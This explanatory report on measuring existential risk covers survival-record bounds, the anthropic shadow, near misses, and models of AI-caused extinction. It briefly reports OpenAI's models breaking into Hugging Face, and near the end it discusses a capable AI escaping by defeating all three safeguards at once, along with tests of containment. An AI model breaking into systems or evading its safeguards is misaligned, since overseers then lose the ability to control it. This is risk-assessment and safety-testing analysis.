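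| Record of survival | Length in years | Annual risk likely below | Annual risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from a fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7 percent, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01 percent. Both are far below the one in six that Ord, a co-author of the study, gives for existential risk from all causes over the next hundred years.

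The method doesn't require anyone to list the causes of extinction. It covers undiscovered natural hazards as well as asteroids and volcanoes, because humanity has lived with them for just as long. The bounds also fit other evidence. Early human species typically lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, and the highest estimate of the mammal extinction rate is about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year. Geologists have identified 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or roughly one every 30 million years.

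Humanity's survival can show that an indicator overestimates the risk. If a model of natural hazards were right that the annual extinction risk was 1 in 1,000 throughout prehistory, humanity would have had about one chance in 10⁸⁷ of surviving 200,000 years. But survival is weak evidence for choosing between low estimates. An annual risk of 1 in a million makes 200,000 years of survival 82 percent likely, and a risk of 1 in a billion makes it almost certain.

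Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the calculation applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. People have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3.7 percent for the annual risk of extinction from them. At that rate, humanity would have about a 2 percent chance of lasting another century. For a technology that is three years old, the exact formula gives a limit of 63 percent per year, which is too high to be useful.

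Modern conditions can also make natural hazards worse. A small asteroid might explode over a city and be mistaken for a nuclear attack, and travellers can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern life would have to have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous for its chance of causing extinction to exceed 1 in 1,000 each year. *Extinction of the human species* reports an objection from the disaster researcher Seth Baum that the survival record doesn't account for how old threats interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation, such as electricity grids, which hunter-gatherers don't depend on.

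The record is also evidence only about extinction. For most of those 200,000 years, no world economy existed that could collapse and no government could have taken over the world, so humanity's survival provides almost no evidence about lock-in.

### The anthropic shadow

Another possible problem with using survival as evidence is that anyone who looks at humanity's past will find that humanity survived, however dangerous that past was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who ignore this will underestimate the risk from events that could have killed everyone. It uses "anthropic shadow" to mean the disasters that survivors cannot find in their own past.

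In their example, there is a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in some period, and intelligent life has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like this:

- 500 have no eruption, and all 500 still have observers.
- 500 have an eruption, and only 50 of these still have observers.

Observers therefore live on 550 planets, and those on 50 of them, or 9 percent, find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50 percent, 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the more observers underestimate its chance. For an event that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues think the historical record should give us no confidence. Some physicists had argued that particle accelerator experiments could not destroy the Earth because more energetic cosmic rays had struck it for billions of years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if cosmic rays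 had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

Humans can study their past only because they survived long enough to become able to, so their record may understate the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could affect their bounds on that risk. If the ability could appear by chance at any time, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two, however slowly it usually appeared. This is because humans have a long past. If extinction were frequent, the few species that developed the ability would have to do so unusually fast, and their past would be short. The distortion becomes serious only if developing the ability always takes nearly 200,000 years. The researchers find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

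Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. In his view, the 5.5 figure leaves out half of the evidence. Suppose observers look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, which life survived. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The chance that a planet has exactly one eruption and survives it is

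11 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰ × 0.1

where *p* is the chance of an eruption and 0.1 is the chance of surviving it. This is 0.05 percent if *p* is 1 in 2 and 3.9 percent if *p* is 1 in 11. The evidence favours 1 in 11, the rate the observers actually see, by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the deadliness of eruptions makes no difference.

The answer reverses if we take survival for granted and ask only how many eruptions the survivors should expect to find. One eruption in 11 periods is then about four times as likely if *p* is 1 in 2. The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence that the world is fairly safe.

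Thomas defends treating life's long survival on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption on Earth can harm her. When Jill learns how long life on Earth has lasted, she undeniably gains evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack could not have found the Earth lifeless, as Jill could have, but he knows the same facts about its history. He also knows that he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that would be evidence about volcanoes. Thomas objects similarly to the correction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested, because it treats the existence of human observers as background when it is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes that evidence, he gets exactly the bound they had before the correction.

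The argument depends on how people should reason about which observer they are, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. His case is still the stronger one, and the office could use the survival record without correcting it. Whether to correct it matters even less for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. If 99.9 percent of nuclear wars left observers, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would change an estimate of 50 percent by a factor of only 1.0005. The short nuclear record is a much bigger problem than the anthropic shadow.

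### Near misses and smaller disasters

A record without catastrophes may still contain events that nearly became one. To turn near misses into a risk estimate, someone has to multiply two numbers:

risk = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare the extinction risk from the Cuban missile crisis with their bounds on natural risk. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and even, and suppose that 0.1 percent of nuclear wars would cause extinction. This gives an extinction risk in 1962 of between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000, at least four times their strictest bound. The comparison depends on the assumed 0.1 percent. At 0.001 percent, the risk would have been no more than 1 in 200,000, well below that bound.

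History puts only a loose limit on the chance that a very large volcanic eruption would kill everyone. One estimate suggests that such eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, so humans have probably lived through about twelve. Surviving all twelve rules out, at the 95 percent level, only a chance above 22 percent per eruption.

People may also misjudge how close a past event came to catastrophe. Ćirković and colleagues describe the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, as perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, because it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later evidence makes such a crash doubtful. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. An office that had used Toba to calibrate its indicators would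 have had to redo the calibration.

Engineers have the same difficulty with self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, it may have prevented a crash or braked unnecessarily. To find out which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model. Similarly, if the office raised an alarm, governments acted on it and no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell from the outcome alone whether the response had prevented a catastrophe or the alarm had been false.

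Good records help in testing an indicator before any catastrophe has happened. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one kind of driving, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only that there were four failures, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four, and the upper limit on their rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 5,500. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious assumptions about the missing details can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An office that collects reports of AI incidents should therefore record what kind of failure each one was and keep the evidence needed to work out how it could have ended.

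Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. Suppose disasters killing at least a million people happen every 20 years. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times rarer, one that kills all 8 billion people should happen about every 160,000 years. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only three times rarer, one should happen about every 1,500 years. There have been too few disasters with more than 100 million deaths to show which pattern is right.

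Both calculations assume that the largest disasters follow the same pattern as smaller ones, but they could be less or more likely than that pattern predicts. A plague may run out of people to infect before it reaches the last remote island, while an AI system able to kill a tenth of humanity might be able to kill everyone. Ćirković and colleagues note a related problem for asteroids. It is unclear at what size an extrapolation should begin, and long-term averages can hide changes in the number that cross the Earth's path. Lock-in may have no smaller version to extrapolate from. Many dictatorships have fallen, but other countries existed to oppose them or to show their citizens an alternative.

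Smaller events are more useful for finding bad indicators than for confirming good ones. If an indicator of lost control over AI had stayed flat in the months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the office would have good reason to drop it. If the indicator had risen, the office would know only that it can give warning of a break-in by a system that people could still stop.

### Models of extinction

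Theory may be a safer way to study an event that nobody wants to cause. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a theoretical model would need in order to be informative about Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the paper's name for the claim that an AI pursuing almost any goal to the limit would wipe out humanity. The paper takes no position on whether the claim is true. Even if it is, it implies extinction only when an AI pursues its goal with unlimited power, which may never be possible.

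Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob replies that the rocket is pointing straight at the Moon now, but the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model can be wrong about many things and still be useful for judging Bob's argument, but not if the Moon doesn't move in it. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a common argument for expecting extinction, and derive from each step a condition that a model must meet to be useful for judging that argument.

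| Step in the argument | What a model must include | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms | Things that matter to humans are not ready-made parts of the model | A game with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" |
| An AI with a faulty goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource | The AI can change or dismantle nearly everything | A virtual conference room full of objects that do nothing |
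| Extreme disruption kills everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and their environment | Human extinction is a possible outcome | A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe without humans |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | The AI has at least one way round its restrictions | A model of the Earth built inside the game *Minecraft* |

The last condition is met if the AI can influence other agents or powerful forces, if it can copy itself, if its restrictions are physical parts of the world that it can tamper with, or if the world works in ways its designers don't know about.

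Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. People must have built or chosen the model because it reasonably represents the real problem. For rigorous proofs, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Mathematicians can do this for some forms of poker but not for the real world, which meets every other condition.

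The test worlds for low-impact agents fall well short of this list. In a grid with two vases, the vases are predefined objects, and no arrangement of the grid represents human extinction. Experiments in these worlds can reveal faults in an impact measure, but they can't show whether a powerful AI would cause extinction.

Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, but the last one requires the model to be simple enough to solve. Kovarik and colleagues fear that no model can meet them all. Researchers could experiment instead, but informative experiments may require building increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger they want to study. If researchers can use neither models nor experiments, extinction caused by AI could be a real risk and still be "invisible" to existing scientific methods.

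Kovarik and colleagues suggest that every informative model may be unsolvable, but nobody has proved this. Their list shows only that many simple models are uninformative. The conditions also come from one argument for extinction. As the researchers point out, a model that meets every requirement except solvability can still be used for experiments. Their conclusion does not support the view that the risk is negligible, because one would expect a lack of scientific evidence for extinction whether or not that view is true.

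### Testing one step at a time

Kovarik and colleagues mention a possible solution, which is to divide the question into smaller ones that simpler models could handle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this by describing a path to catastrophe as a series of steps, each of which needs its own evidence. It warns that evidence for one step "does not automatically support the entire pathway". People could test most of the steps without risking a catastrophe.

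| Step | How people might test it |
|---|---|
| An AI system does something hazardous | Repeated trials in contained simulations |
| The effects reach the real world | Incident records and deliberate attempts to break containment |
| The effects spread widely | Records of past outages and tests of how systems depend on one another |
| People fail to stop them | Unannounced drills |
| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | Regional disasters and simulations, as partial evidence |
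| Preservation and recovery fail | No direct test |

Even incomplete measurements can set an upper limit on the risk. Suppose the first step has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given year, and the next three have chances of 20, 10 and 10 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that this path ends in an existential catastrophe can't be higher than that, even if the last two steps are certain to follow. If new drills showed that people fail to stop 30 percent of widespread incidents instead of 10 percent, the limit would triple, and the office would have a change to report that quarter. With only these figures, the risk could be anywhere from zero to the limit.

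Testing steps separately also takes far fewer trials. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards, and a disaster requires all three to fail. If testers run 3,000 trials of each safeguard, or 9,000 in total, without a failure, they can show that each fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is less than one in a billion. Showing that by testing all three together would take three billion trials.

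This saving in trials depends on the safeguards failing independently, which separate trials do not test. Suppose a fault in shared software disables all three safeguards once in 100,000 trials. The system would fail at least 10,000 times as often as calculated, and 9,000 trials would have only about a 9 percent chance of revealing the fault. A capable AI system that wanted to escape might also attack all three safeguards at once. Testers would have to try to defeat all three together, and drills would have to imitate the conditions that the earlier steps create, because people who can stop an incident on an ordinary day may fail when their communications are already down.

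Gradual disempowerment follows a different path, whose last step is people losing every realistic way to regain their influence. An office could test part of that step by asking a bank or a ministry to work without its AI systems for a week. If the staff could no longer do the work, people would have lost one way to regain their influence there. But an organisation that passed might still be unable to give up its AI systems permanently if its competitors kept theirs.

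The steps that separate a global catastrophe from an existential one remain the hardest to test. *Extinction of the human species* reports one team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, mostly from famine. It also reports that another team expects fires to put much less soot into the upper atmosphere. Measurements of smoke from large wildfires could help settle that disagreement, but they would not show whether the survivors of such a famine could rebuild civilisation. No smaller experiment would reproduce a world in which nobody outside the disaster is left to help.
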